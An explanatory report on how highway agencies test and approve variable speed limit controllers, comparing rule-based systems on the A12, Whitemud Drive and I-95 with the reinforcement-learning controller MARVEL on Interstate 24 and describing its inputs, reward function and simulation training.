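# Validating a Learned Variable Speed Limit Controller: From Simulation to the Road, and What It Shows About Assurance in Critical Infrastructure

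## What does a variable speed limit controller do, and what changes when it is learned?

A variable speed limit (VSL) is a speed limit that appears on electronic signs and changes with traffic, weather or incidents. Highway agencies have used such limits since the 1960s, when New Jersey installed them on 148 miles of its Turnpike. The Netherlands, England, Finland and Germany later built their own systems. A computer program called the controller sets the limits. Nearly all controllers are rule-based, meaning that engineers have written every response as thresholds and conditions. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) lists ten existing systems in Europe and North America, all rule-based.

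A neural network has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville, Tennessee, since March 8, 2024. That stretch carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Researchers at Vanderbilt University trained the network in a traffic simulator. Before it could run the signs, someone had to determine whether it would behave sensibly on a real road, but highway agencies had developed their checks for programs that an engineer can read.

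### From the radar to the driver and back

On I-24 the signs hang from gantries, which are structures over the road spaced about half a mile apart. There are 34 westbound, towards Nashville, and 33 eastbound. Traffic engineers call the direction traffic comes from "upstream" and the direction it is going "downstream", so a driver heading into a jam is upstream of it.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the control cycle. Radar units placed roughly every 0.3 miles report speed, volume (how many vehicles pass) and occupancy (the share of time that a sensor has a vehicle in front of it) every 30 seconds. Occupancy helps distinguish a nearly empty road from a standing queue, since few vehicles pass the sensor in either case. Software averages the readings over 90 seconds to reduce noise and feeds them to the controller, which computes a new limit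 for every gantry every 30 seconds. The limits then go to the traffic management center, the control room where staff and software supervise the highway. The software there checks that the limits break no operating constraint and posts them. Drivers may or may not slow down, and the radar measures the resulting traffic.

Because of the averaging, the controller always works from slightly old data. In 90 seconds, a car at 70 mph covers 1.75 miles and passes three or four gantries.

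The most dangerous spot is the back of a queue. When Zhang and colleagues traced a simulated vehicle through the measured speeds of one morning rush hour, its speed sometimes changed by more than 50 mph as it reached one slow patch after another. A driver who reaches such a patch at full speed has to brake hard, as does everyone behind. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a driver who has already slowed to 40 mph needs only about a third of the distance needed at 70 mph. Castro and Barbour (2025) gave the same reasoning from the agency's side in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, arguing that lower limits before the queue should reduce the speed differences between vehicles and therefore the likelihood of a crash.

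A crash also creates a queue, and the crashes this queue causes are called secondary crashes. In NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*, a state official said that secondary crashes are often more serious than the first incident and that preventing them was one of the main reasons for installing the signs.

### Who obeys the signs

Some agencies post advisory speeds, which drivers may ignore without penalty. Others post regulatory limits, which police can enforce. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023) described the I-24 signs as "Regulatory not Advisory" in a conference presentation. A driver who ignores them can get a ticket, but police may not enforce the limits in practice. Virginia's limits on Interstate 95 are also regulatory, but Cho, Robartes and Fontaine (2025) noted in *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95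 Variable Speed Limit System* that state law did not support speed cameras there and that police made no concentrated effort to enforce the limits. Many systems abroad use automated enforcement, so their results are a poor guide to American roads.

The compliance rate is the share of drivers who obey the posted limit. It is hard to measure because roadside sensors often report average speeds rather than the speeds of individual cars. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) instead counted the 30-second intervals in which a lane's average speed kept to the limit, with a 5 mph margin. By that measure, compliance was lowest in the fast lane and highest in the slow lane, and it was worse on the morning drive into Nashville than on the afternoon drive home. However, traffic in a jam can count as compliant even though no driver has chosen to obey the limit,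 and Gu and Han suspected that ramps hold down speeds in the slow lane. The limit can still slow drivers who don't choose to obey it, because a small number of cars that keep to it can hold back many others behind them.

*Variable Speed Limit (VSL) Best Management Practice* reports that drivers appear to comply better with limits set for weather and road conditions than with limits set for congestion. A plausible reason is that drivers can see rain but not a queue two miles ahead.

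### Safety or throughput

A controller can aim to prevent crashes or to get more vehicles through. For the second aim, it tries to shrink stop-and-go waves, the slow patches that form in dense traffic and travel backwards through it. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) gives the waves' upstream speed as 10 to 20 km/h (about 6 to 12 mph). Vehicles leave the front of a wave at a rate up to 25% below the road's capacity. If lower limits upstream reduce the inflow enough that fewer vehicles join the wave than leave it, the wave shrinks and the lost capacity returns.

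Engineers tested a wave-suppressing algorithm called SPECIALIST on 14 km of the Dutch A12, and it resolved nearly 80% of the waves when it was active. But He and colleagues point out that it often switched on for other kinds of jam, and that the lowered limits sometimes set off new waves. They think the A12 trial may be the only field test of such a strategy so far.

On I-24, safety is the main aim. The traffic management center requires posted limits to stay close to actual speeds so that staff can easily explain them to motorists, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more exotic ways of dissolving traffic waves. Castro and Barbour did not expect the system to do much about everyday congestion, because the area is growing so fast. The choice of aim determines which test results count as bad. A controller that prevents some crashes but slightly lengthens the rush-hour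 queue would fail if judged on congestion, even though it improved safety.

### The speed-matching algorithm

The rule-based controller that ran on I-24 before the network is the speed-matching algorithm. It tries to show drivers the speed of the slow traffic they are about to meet. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, it works like this:

1. The controller compares volume, speed and occupancy near each gantry with preset thresholds. If the readings cross them for long enough, the gantry activates.
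2. It takes the slowest speed measured within a set distance of the gantry and rounds it to the nearest 10 mph.
3. It keeps the result between 30 and 70 mph.
4. Going upstream from there, it raises the limit by 10 mph per gantry until it is back at the normal limit.

The last step satisfies the step-down rule, which allows limits to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic.

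In this example, a driver passes five gantries, A to E, spaced half a mile apart, and there is a queue at E. The speeds are invented, and for simplicity each gantry uses only the sensor beside it.

| Gantry | Slowest measured speed (mph) | Limit before step 4 | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 68 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 66 | 70 | 40 |
| E | 18 | 30 | 30 |

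At E, the 18 rounds to 20, and the minimum limit raises it to 30. Traffic is flowing freely at B, C and D, so those gantries would show 70 if each worked alone. Step 4 lowers them to 60, 50 and 40. The limit therefore falls from 70 to 30 in four drops of 10 mph, spread over four half-mile gaps. That distance matches the two-mile "heads up" that the department promised drivers in NewsChannel 5's *Putting a brake on traffic nightmares*.

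If the tail of the queue moves at the speed of a stop-and-go wave, it takes between two and a half and five minutes to grow back to D. Once the readings at D have crossed the thresholds for long enough, D drops to 30 and the staircase moves one gantry upstream, with 60 at A, 50 at B and 40 at C. Until then, D still shows 40 to drivers who are already at the queue. This delay is the usual complaint against rule-based controllers, which are also criticized for keeping limits low after the road has cleared. Limits may at least rise quickly, since no step rule applies where traffic is speeding up.

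### Learning a controller instead of writing one

Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a policy learned by trial and error. At each time step the learner receives an observation, which for a gantry on I-24 is a few speed and occupancy readings plus the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. It picks an action, here one of five limits from 30 to 70 mph, and then receives a reward, a number that engineers have defined to be high when things go well. The policy maps observations to actions and is, in this case, a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

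What training tries to maximize is not the next reward but a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ is a number a little below 1. Zhang and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 60 steps ahead still counts for about 0.55 of an immediate one. Because later rewards count, the policy can in principle learn to lower a limit before a queue gets worse, where a threshold rule has to wait for the threshold.

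Learning this way involves many bad decisions, which no agency would allow on a live highway, so the policy is trained in a microsimulation, a computer model that moves each vehicle by rules for following other cars and changing lanes. If the simulated drivers behave unrealistically, the policy learns from that too. Penalizing a behaviour in the reward function also makes it rare but does not forbid it, and in simulation the trained policies still occasionally broke the step-down rule despite the penalty.

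Accounts differ on whether the I-24 system keeps learning. Castro and Barbour wrote that it "is now learning from real-world scenarios". The developers say they trained the policy in simulation and then extracted it for use on the road, and their 2023 paper lists training on recorded highway data as future work. The developers' account is more specific. It also describes a system that is easier to test, because test results for a fixed network stay valid until someone retrains it.

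### What an engineer can no longer read

The table above shows what gantry C will display under the speed-matching algorithm if traffic at E drops to 18 mph, and a person can work it out by hand. Virginia's controller on Interstate 95 is more complex, with a mode that tries to detect unstable traffic before it breaks down, but its rules are still simple enough for a person to follow. In February 2023, its engineers lowered one threshold for left-lane occupancy from 22 to 20 percent, so an occupancy of 21 percent now meets a condition for lowering the speed limit that it didn't meet before.

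A neural network has no such line to look up. It computes its output by multiplying and adding the inputs with weights that no engineer chose. A tester can quickly compute the output for any one input, but that doesn't show what the network will do with inputs nobody tried. Zhang and colleagues needed a separate analysis to find out which inputs drive the policy's choices. They examined six kinds of change in the posted limit, such as a drop from 70 to 30, using five recorded samples of each. Local speed and occupancy mattered most when traffic was entering or leaving congestion, and the downstream gantry's limit mattered more in between. These results are reassuring, but they come from only thirty samples.

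The other option is to run the learned controller beside the existing software and watch it. When Vanderbilt's team first did this in the control room, operators gave the controller a thumbs up for about five minutes and then a thumbs down. "Hey, it failed in the first 10 minutes," Daniel Work, one of the developers, recalled in Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway*. The team changed the system before launch.

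Rule-based controllers also need testing. An engineer can read a rule to find out what the sign will show, but not how drivers will respond. Virginia's engineers tuned their thresholds in simulation before launch and still had to change them after eight months on the road. But testers of a rule-based controller already know what the sign will show and only have to find out how it affects traffic, while testers of a learned policy have to establish both.

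### How a speed limit controller fails

Highways are critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would disrupt public safety or the economy. A highway controller affects many people at once. All 67 gantries on I-24 run the same neural network, so a flaw in it can appear at any of them.

A speed limit controller fails very differently from a self-driving car, whose software can steer it into a barrier. The controller acts only through drivers, who can see the road and may disregard the sign, so most of its errors have no visible result. Even when an error is followed by a crash, the crash might have happened anyway.

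Zhang and colleagues define two kinds of error strictly. A missed warning occurs when a vehicle drops below 30 mph between two gantries and the first gantry was not showing 30 when the vehicle passed it. A sign showing 50 therefore counts as a miss, even though it gave the driver some warning. A false warning occurs when a gantry shows 30 but the vehicle never slows to 40 or below after passing it. Warnings can also come late, when the right limit is posted after the drivers who needed it have passed. A sudden drop in the limit from 70 to 30 can itself do harm, because it may provoke the hard braking that the system is meant to prevent.

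Loss of trust takes longer to appear. *Physics-Informed Teacher-Student Ensemble Learning for Traffic State Estimation* (2026) warns that drivers who do not understand why a limit changed may be confused or ignore it. One policy that Vanderbilt's team tried in simulation posted the maximum limit over congested traffic, and its developers worried that drivers would stop believing the signs. Gu and Han see a similar risk on the real I-24, where weak enforcement could lead commuters to adapt to "violating the VSL". Once drivers are used to ignoring the signs, correct warnings also lose their effect.

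## How do highway agencies test and approve conventional speed limit controllers?

A highway agency follows a fairly standard process to test and approve a conventional controller. It first writes a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and for what purpose. It turns that into requirements, such as a maximum drop of 10 mph between signs, and chooses a design. Engineers may then test the control logic in a traffic simulator. The supplier demonstrates the equipment and software at its own premises (the factory acceptance test) and again after installation on the road (the site acceptance test). Operators at the traffic management center agree to take over the system. A year or more later, researchers compare the road before and after the system was installed.

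### What federal rules require

In the United States, federal law covers only part of this route. Since 2001, a regulation called 23 CFR 940 has applied to "intelligent transportation systems", the trade's name for electronics and software that manage traffic, whenever an agency builds them with money from the federal Highway Trust Fund. It requires a "systems engineering analysis" with seven items, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Systems Engineering for ITS* lists. Two of them concern procurement options and how the project fits into the region's wider plan for such systems. The other five overlap with the usual route like this:

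| Step | Does the federal rule require it? |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | In part: the analysis must set out each agency's role |
| Requirements | Yes |
| Design | The analysis must compare alternative configurations and technologies |
| Simulation | No |
| Factory and site acceptance tests | The analysis must identify testing procedures, but the rule names no particular test and sets no pass mark |
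| Operator sign-off | No, but the analysis must cover the procedures and resources for running the system |
| Before-and-after evaluation | No |

An agency must show that it has complied before it is authorized to spend the money, according to H-GAC, the regional planning council for the Houston area. The U.S. Department of Transportation withholds trust fund money from projects that don't conform. States can go further: MnDOT's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Systems Engineering (SE)* extends the process to state-funded projects in Minnesota that connect to other intelligent transportation systems.

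The amount of work depends on the project's risk. If experienced users are extending a familiar system and nobody is writing new software, the agency can reuse old documents. New software raises the risk, and the agency "should consider" writing new documents. The Federal Highway Administration also publishes model documents for traffic signals, message signs and cameras, but lists none for variable speed limits. In a later memorandum, the Administration tells readers to avoid imposing requirements beyond those in the law.

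The mandatory requirements mostly concern documentation. An agency could satisfy all seven items without measuring how often its controller posts a sensible limit, and the same items apply to a threshold rule and a neural network. Simulation, trials and evaluations are customary but not required. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes before-and-after comparison as the typical way to judge large projects, using measures that agencies choose partly based on the data they have.

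Three deployments show how much this custom varies.

### The A12: limits from shock-wave theory

SPECIALIST, the Dutch wave-suppressing algorithm, is unusual because its designers derived the limits from traffic theory instead of setting them by experience. The theory needs three quantities for each stretch of traffic: density (vehicles per kilometre), speed, and flow (vehicles per hour), which is density times speed. The boundary between two stretches a and b then moves at

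(flow of a − flow of b) / (density of a − density of b)

and a negative result means that the boundary moves upstream.

Here is an example with invented numbers, all per lane:

| Traffic | Density (vehicles/km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |
| In the jam | 95 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Slowed by lower limits | 15 | 60 | 900 |

With free-flowing traffic on both sides, each end of the jam moves at (1,500 − 60) / (15 − 95) = −18 km/h, so the jam travels upstream and keeps its length. When the signs upstream lower the limit to 60 km/h, density there initially stays at 15 vehicles per km because no vehicles have entered or left, so the flow falls to 900 vehicles per hour. The tail of the jam now moves at (900 − 60) / (15 − 95) = −10.5 km/h, while the head still moves at −18 km/h. The jam therefore shortens by 7.5 km per hour, and a 1 km jam disappears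 in eight minutes.

During those eight minutes the tail moves 1.4 km upstream, and the last slowed vehicle to reach it drives 8 km. The lower limits therefore have to cover 9.4 km from the start. The algorithm does this calculation for each jam it detects and activates only if there is enough free-flowing road upstream. It also checks that traffic is moving faster than the limit it would post, and that the planned sequence of traffic states is physically consistent. Afterwards it lifts the limits from the front, assuming that traffic leaves a 60 km/h zone more efficiently than it leaves a standing queue.

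Before the trial, simulations had shown that the SPECIALIST algorithm could resolve shock waves and save about as much time as more complicated methods. *The expected effectivity of the dynamic speed limit algorithm SPECIALIST* (Hegyi, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2009) then estimated its effectiveness from recorded field data. The road test ran from September 2009 to February 2010, and *Dynamic speed limit control to resolve shock waves on freeways* (Hegyi and Hoogendoorn) reports 242 activations in 149 days.

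| Type of jam | Activations | Resolved | Average time saved per activation (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving waves | 115 | 77% | 35 |
| Other jams | 127 | 41% | 2 |

More than half of the activations were thus for jams that the theory doesn't cover, including queues at on-ramps, behind crashes and, in a few cases, behind snowplows. This happened because the algorithm declares a wave wherever speed is at most 50 km/h and flow is at most 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane, without checking whether the head of the jam moves upstream. That check would take time, and the designers wanted to act early.

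The simulations had also overestimated how stable traffic would be. With the first settings, which came from simulation and recorded data, each activation set off an average of 0.33 new jams upstream. The engineers lowered the target density in the slowed zone from 28 to 26 vehicles per km per lane, and by the last month the average was 0.07. He and colleagues suspect that some simulation models are too stable to reproduce the breakdowns that imperfect human driving causes. A later section discusses how far a simulator can be calibrated against such behaviour.

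Another change, in February 2010, made the algorithm reject fewer waves as unresolvable. Activations rose from 1.7 a day in the first weeks to 2.9. New jams downstream also rose, from at most 0.03 per activation to 0.15. Hegyi and Hoogendoorn do not discuss this increase.

The 77% also leaves out the waves that the algorithm classified as unresolvable and left alone. The researchers judged each case by eye from plots of speed, density and flow, which they admit is not rigorous. The trial had no control group, so to calculate the time saved, they assumed that each jam would otherwise have lasted an hour, with 1,500 vehicles per hour leaving each lane.

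Drivers' speeds are another reason to ask how many waves would have dissolved without the lower limits. The algorithm was configured for an average speed of 70 km/h under a 60 km/h sign, but drivers averaged 83 km/h in the zone meant to reduce the flow into the jam. At that speed, the example jam above would take about 19 minutes to dissolve, and the limits would have to cover some 30 km, more than twice the length of the test road. Real jams differ from the example, so this doesn't refute the result, but it suggests that the theory may not explain all of the successes.

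The trial was part of a programme that the Dutch transport ministry supported. *Results of field trials with dynamic speed limits in the Netherlands* (2011) reports on the same six months and on a second algorithm that lowered limits in heavy rain. The evaluation covered driver behaviour, traffic flow, safety, air quality, noise and public acceptance, and found few or no unwanted side effects. The Dutch tested on the road itself for a limited time, and engineers changed the settings during the trial. The American rule, 23 CFR 940, instead requires documents before construction and does not require measurements afterwards.

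### Whitemud Drive: limits from a traffic model

In August 2015, Edmonton in Canada tried a controller with no thresholds for an engineer to look up. It used model predictive control, which works by simulating the near future over and over and choosing the action with the best predicted result. Wang, Seraj and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation of Variable Speed Limits*, describe the cycle:

1. Sensors in the road report volume, speed and occupancy every 20 seconds, and software fills in missing values.
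2. A traffic model called METANET predicts the next five minutes for possible sequences of speed limits. It treats traffic as a fluid: the vehicles in a segment are those already there, plus those entering, minus those leaving. Speeds drift towards what is normal for the density, with adjustments for traffic arriving from behind and for density ahead.
3. The software picks the sequence with the best score.
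4. The signs get only the first minute of that sequence, and the cycle starts again with fresh data.

The score to minimize is

α₁ × total travel time − α₂ × total distance travelled

summed over all vehicles, where α₁ and α₂ are weights. The second term is necessary because a controller could cut travel time on the road simply by keeping cars off it.

The search covers every sequence the constraints permit. If a sign can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, five successive decisions give 3⁵ = 243 sequences, and the number multiplies if several signs can vary independently. An engineer can inspect the model and the score and rerun any decision, but has to run the program to know what the sign will show at an occupancy of 21 percent.

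*Implementing Model Predictive Control based Variable Speed Limit on Urban Freeways* (Bie, 2016) identifies the software's two known weak points as the sensors, which sometimes lost a lane's data for more than a day, and the accuracy of the prediction model. The method had worked in simulation, but nobody had tested it on a real road.

Edmonton released its controller in two stages. First, the software ran without sending anything to the signs so that the team could find bugs. Then five portable signs showed its recommendations during rush hours for about four weeks. The speeds were advisory, and an operator had to approve each one after checking the traffic cameras. Wang and colleagues note that Minnesota had also required operators to verify the limits its system calculated.

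The live stage soon showed that the signs changed too slowly when traffic suddenly slowed. At first, each recommendation stayed up for five minutes and could change by at most 10 km/h. On August 12, speeds at the bottleneck suddenly fell from about 80 to 40 km/h. A sign needs four steps to follow such a drop, which takes at least 15 minutes. On August 17, the team cut the interval to one minute. The signs then kept up better but changed more often, which Wang and colleagues thought might be a safety risk.

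On the seven days Wang and colleagues analysed, average speed at the main bottleneck was 3.5 to 19.5 km/h higher than on comparison days without the signs. But the comparison is weak. All seven days with the signs were in August, while there were only four comparison days, all in May, and one of them, May 14, was used in three of the seven pairs. Wang and colleagues matched the days on traffic volume and found no significant difference at the bottleneck, but May and August may have differed in other ways. For August 12, total travel time fell by 23% at the bottleneck but by only 2.6% along the whole corridor. Vehicles also covered 13% more distance on the corridor that afternoon, so either the signs let the road carry far more traffic or the two days were less alike than the match implies.

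Wang and colleagues made no comparison with a rule-based controller either. They left that to a future test, which probably did not follow soon. Global News' *Whitemud Drive speed suggestion project not moving forward despite success* reported that the city had no money for a permanent system, that staff had updated the signs by hand during the pilot, and that a required winter test had yet to be done. The city put the gain in peak speed at 30 km/h, 50% more than the gain on the best day in the published results.

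Edmonton's permission to use the road thus rested on a traffic model, with a human checking each output. This arrangement was reasonable for five advisory signs over four weeks, but checking each output would be much harder on I-24, which has 67 gantries and updates around the clock.

### Interstate 95: thresholds, then a year of crashes

Virginia's system was a permanent installation from the start. It covers 15 miles of northbound Interstate 95 near Fredericksburg, with 24 pairs of signs about 0.6 miles apart, and cost about $10 million. The usual problem there is weekend holiday traffic. The controller calculates a limit for each pair of signs from volume, occupancy and speed in the left lane, where interchanges disturb traffic least. It then smooths the limits along the road so that drivers do not see abrupt changes between signs. The step-down rule is the same as on I-24.

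Approval to switch it on relied on this readable logic and on simulations that reproduced recorded traffic. The state and its consultants continued to monitor and adjust it after the launch in June 2022. The formal evaluation by Cho and colleagues could not have been a condition for going live, because it appeared in January 2025. It covers operation only until November 30, 2023, when the engineers changed the algorithm again and raised the minimum limit from 35 to 40 mph, so the version it assessed had been out of service for more than a year when it was published.

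Its design is the most careful of the three. The new sensors had collected only twelve weeks of data before the signs went live. The researchers ran the control algorithm on those data to work out which limits it would have posted. They could then compare drivers who saw a 55 mph sign with drivers who met similar traffic but saw no such sign. They excluded periods with little traffic, bad weather, roadworks or other disruptive events.

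Drivers slowed down where the signs showed 45 or 55 mph, with average speeds up to 4 or 5 mph lower than before. At 55 mph signs, between 50 and 62% of vehicles stayed below 65 mph, compared with 38% before. The signs made little difference in free-flowing traffic or in solid congestion, where the other cars set the speed.

The effect on travel times was mixed. Over the whole week, the average trip took 1.2% longer than the year before. Travel times fell by 8.5% on Sundays but rose by 20.5% on Fridays, and the researchers could not explain the Friday increase. Friday traffic had declined slightly, and they saw no sign of longer queues spilling back from the construction site to the north. Drivers slowing down to obey the signs may be part of the reason.

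For safety, Cho and colleagues compared one year on each side of the launch:

| Crashes | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 291 | 286 |
| Fatal or injury | 67 | 58 |
| Rear-end | 178 | 159 |
| Secondary | 25 | 31 |
| In bad weather | 35 | 82 |

A drop from 67 to 58 is weak evidence on its own, because two such counts can easily differ by ten or so by chance. The neighbouring roads strengthen the case, because fatal and injury crashes on the stretches just north and south, and on the southbound side, rose from 100 to 140 in total. If the northbound section had followed the same trend, it would have had about 94 such crashes instead of 58. But the neighbouring roads are an imperfect control group, and the northern stretch, which had the most crashes of this kind, was next to a major construction project for most of that time.

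Other figures are harder to interpret. In the middle section, where the tail of the queue usually sits and a warning should help most, crashes fell from 133 to 85. In the southern section they rose from 39 to 79, and the evaluation doesn't explain why. Secondary crashes, which such signs are supposed to prevent, rose from 25 to 31. Cho and colleagues think bad weather may be the cause, since it was present in 18 of the 31, compared with 3 of the 25 the year before.

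They estimate a net annual benefit of $2.57 million, which is $4.90 million from changes in crashes minus $2.33 million for added delay. Nearly all of the crash benefit comes from nine fewer fatal and injury crashes, valued at $550,747 each. With four fewer instead of nine, the same calculation would give a net loss. The researchers call the estimate very preliminary and recommend reassessing it after three years of data. That seems right, because the results are encouraging but one year of crash data can't show whether the system works.

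### Has any agency listed everything its controller might do?

None of the three evaluations reports an attempt to test every case, and the number of cases makes that impractical. Virginia's signs can show six limits. If all six were available at each of the 24 locations, the step-down rule would still allow about 10¹⁵ patterns along the road. Each pattern can result from many combinations of sensor readings, and the controller's output also depends on its state a minute earlier.

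Engineers can partly avoid checking all 10¹⁵ cases by reasoning about the rules. If the last step of a program corrects every limit that is more than 10 mph below the one before it, either by raising that limit or by lowering the one before it, then no pattern the program produces will break the step-down rule. Engineers can show in a similar way that no limit can fall below the minimum. This is the main advantage of readable logic, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to write into the code.

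Virginia's signs receive their limits over a cellular network. Throughout the evaluation, connection problems delayed or dropped some updates, and sometimes the two signs of a pair showed different limits. Cho and colleagues logged 2,143 hours of outages, about 17% of the period, though often only a few signs were affected. They excluded those hours when measuring how drivers responded, to show "ideal" performance, but included them in the crash counts. Wang and colleagues report that failed detectors in Florida led a rule-based system to make rush-hour congestion worse.

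It also doesn't cover the traffic. A reader of SPECIALIST's two thresholds could have seen before the trial that a queue behind a snowplow might trigger them, but only the road trial showed that more than half of the activations would come from jams that the theory doesn't describe.

None of the three evaluations mentions a pass mark fixed in advance, such as a road at least as safe as before. The agencies relied on a few guaranteed properties, some simulation, and people who watched the system and changed it when something looked wrong. Making those changes depends on being able to find the cause. When SPECIALIST set off new jams, its engineers knew which density setting to lower, and Edmonton's team could trace the slow signs to a five-minute timer. A neural network that posts a strange limit has no such setting to adjust, so its developers have to retrain it or add a rule around it, then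 test it again.

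## How was the learned controller for Interstate 24 compared with the deployed rule in simulation?

Vanderbilt's team calls its learned controller MARVEL, short for Multi-Agent Reinforcement-learning for large-scale Variable spEed Limits. Before letting it control the real signs, the team compared it with the deployed speed-matching rule in a simulated copy of I-24. MARVEL evened out speeds about as well as the rule did, and in two of three scenarios it delayed traffic less. In the third, which had the low compliance rate the team expected on the real road, the two controllers were nearly tied.

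The same team had already tried a cruder design, summarized in US DOT's *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024). Its signs could show only 30, 50 or 70 mph. The simulation had ten signs on a seven-mile stretch, and 5% of drivers obeyed them. With 1,850 vehicles per hour entering each lane, the controller lowered the team's measure of speed variation from 0.52 to 0.35 and increased total delay by 5%. With 1,950 vehicles, it lowered the measure from 0.52 to 0.36 and increased delay by 6.5%. But this version could not have warned drivers of a queue on I-24 without breaking the step-down rule, which even a drop from 70 to 50 violates. MARVEL's five possible limits are only 10 mph apart.

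### One network for all gantries

Each gantry has its own "agent", which is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever picks the actions. However, Zhang and colleagues gave all the agents the same network with the same weights, so two gantries with identical readings would get identical treatment. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. A plain network of that size has about 4,900 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. It takes five inputs:

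- the speed at the gantry's own sensor
- the occupancy at that sensor
- the speed at the sensor of the next gantry upstream
- the occupancy at that upstream sensor
- the limit that the software has just chosen for the next gantry downstream

The software rescales each input to a number between 0 and 1. Lab-Work's *MARL-Based VSL Controllers*, the team's released code and data, lists the same five inputs in a recording from I-24 on the morning of April 22, 2024. The policy therefore receives the same kinds of input on the road as in simulation.

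The cruder design also used volume. The team dropped it after finding that it told the agents little and might mislead them.

None of the inputs measures traffic further downstream than the gantry's own sensor, so only the neighbour's limit can indicate a queue beyond it. The software therefore starts with the most downstream gantry, which receives 70 in place of a neighbour's limit, and works upstream. In the earlier example with gantries A to E and a queue at E, the software would first choose 30 for E. That 30 becomes an input for D, D's limit becomes an input for C, and so on. The signs change only once every gantry has a limit, so a single round of decisions can carry the warning from E to A.

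This arrangement lets the team train on a few gantries and then run the same network on many more. It also passes errors upstream. If a faulty sensor makes E show 30 on a clear road, the gantries before it will probably step their limits down too, as they would under the speed-matching algorithm.

### The reward

The reward for each gantry at each step is a weighted sum of three terms:

reward = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.5 × mobility + 0.3 × step-down

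**Adaptability** is −10 if traffic at the gantry is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30, and 0 otherwise. It discourages limits that look absurd to drivers stuck in a jam.

**Mobility** rises with the speed of traffic:

(e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

where v is the measured speed in mph, capped at 70. The term is 0 when traffic stands still and 1 when it moves at 70 mph or more.

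**Step-down** punishes limits that fall too steeply. If the limit at a gantry is more than 10 mph above the limit at the next gantry downstream, the term is

−2 × (limit here − limit at next gantry downstream) / 10

The step-down term is positive if a gantry shows 50 and the next gantry downstream shows 40, if they show 60 and then 50, or if they show 70 and then either 60 or 70. The term is 0 if the next gantry shows 30 and this one shows 30 or 40. Either speed can be right here, since the queue may or may not have reached this gantry, and the team did not want the step-down term to conflict with the adaptability term. The term is always 0 for the most downstream gantry.

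Take gantry D in the earlier example. Traffic there flows at 66 mph, and E, half a mile further on, shows 30. Suppose the policy chooses 60 for D. The adaptability term is 0 because traffic is faster than 35 mph. The mobility term is (e^(66/70) − 1) / (e − 1) = 0.91. The step-down term is −2 × (60 − 30) / 10 = −6. The reward is therefore

0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.3 × (−6) = −1.34

The same calculation for every possible limit, before and after the queue reaches D, gives this:

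| Limit at D (mph) | Reward with traffic at 66 mph | Reward with traffic at 18 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.46 | −1.91 |
| 50 | −0.74 | −3.11 |
| 60 | −1.34 | −3.71 |
| 70 | −1.94 | −4.31 |

With the queue at D, a limit of 30 is clearly best. With free-flowing traffic at D, the speed-matching algorithm would post 40, but limits of 30 and 40 give exactly the same immediate reward. Any preference for 40 must therefore come from later rewards, for example because a needlessly low limit slows traffic.

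The mobility term is the same in every row because, in Zhang and colleagues' formula, it depends on how fast traffic is moving and not on the limit the sign shows. A limit can affect the term only afterwards, through the drivers who respond to it.

The weights can also mislead readers about priorities. Mobility has the largest weight, but it can never add more than 0.5 per step. Showing the wrong limit in a jam subtracts 2, and a drop of 20 mph between gantries subtracts 1.2. The team chose the weights by trying different values and keeping the ones that performed best, so the weights don't reflect a judgement about how much delay a safer road is worth.

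### Training on one traffic jam

Zhang and colleagues trained the network in TransModeler, a commercial microsimulation program, on a seven-mile, four-lane stretch of westbound I-24 with three ramps. The stretch had 15 signs, one every half mile. The eight signs upstream of a busy on-ramp were agents, and the rest kept a fixed limit. The team chose eight by trial and error because that was enough to handle varied traffic without requiring too much computation.

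Each training run simulates one traffic jam, from when it forms to when it clears. After a ten-minute warm-up, 1,850 vehicles per hour enter each highway lane for an hour, while about 1,000 per hour enter each of the ramp's two lanes. In total, about 9,400 vehicles per hour head towards the merge, and a queue forms. In the second hour, the highway inflow halves, reducing the total to about 5,700 vehicles per hour, and the queue clears. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obey the signs, because the team expected low compliance on American roads.

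The learning algorithm was Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO), which trains a policy network and a critic network together. The policy chooses the speed limits. The critic estimates the expected reward, which training uses as a baseline for evaluating each limit. The critic uses information from all eight gantries, which helps them learn to coordinate. It is needed only during training, so on the road the policy can run on its five local inputs. MAPPO also restricts how much the policy can change in one update.

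Each run has 120 one-minute steps. The real system updates twice as often, using readings averaged over 90 seconds instead of 60.

Training took about 12.5 hours on one computer with a consumer graphics card. The team repeated it with three random seeds (starting points) to see whether the result depended on luck. The rewards rose quickly over the first 10,000 steps, or about 83 passes through the two-hour jam. After that they fluctuated, though the step-down term generally kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the difficulty of coordinating the agents and the conflict between safety and mobility.

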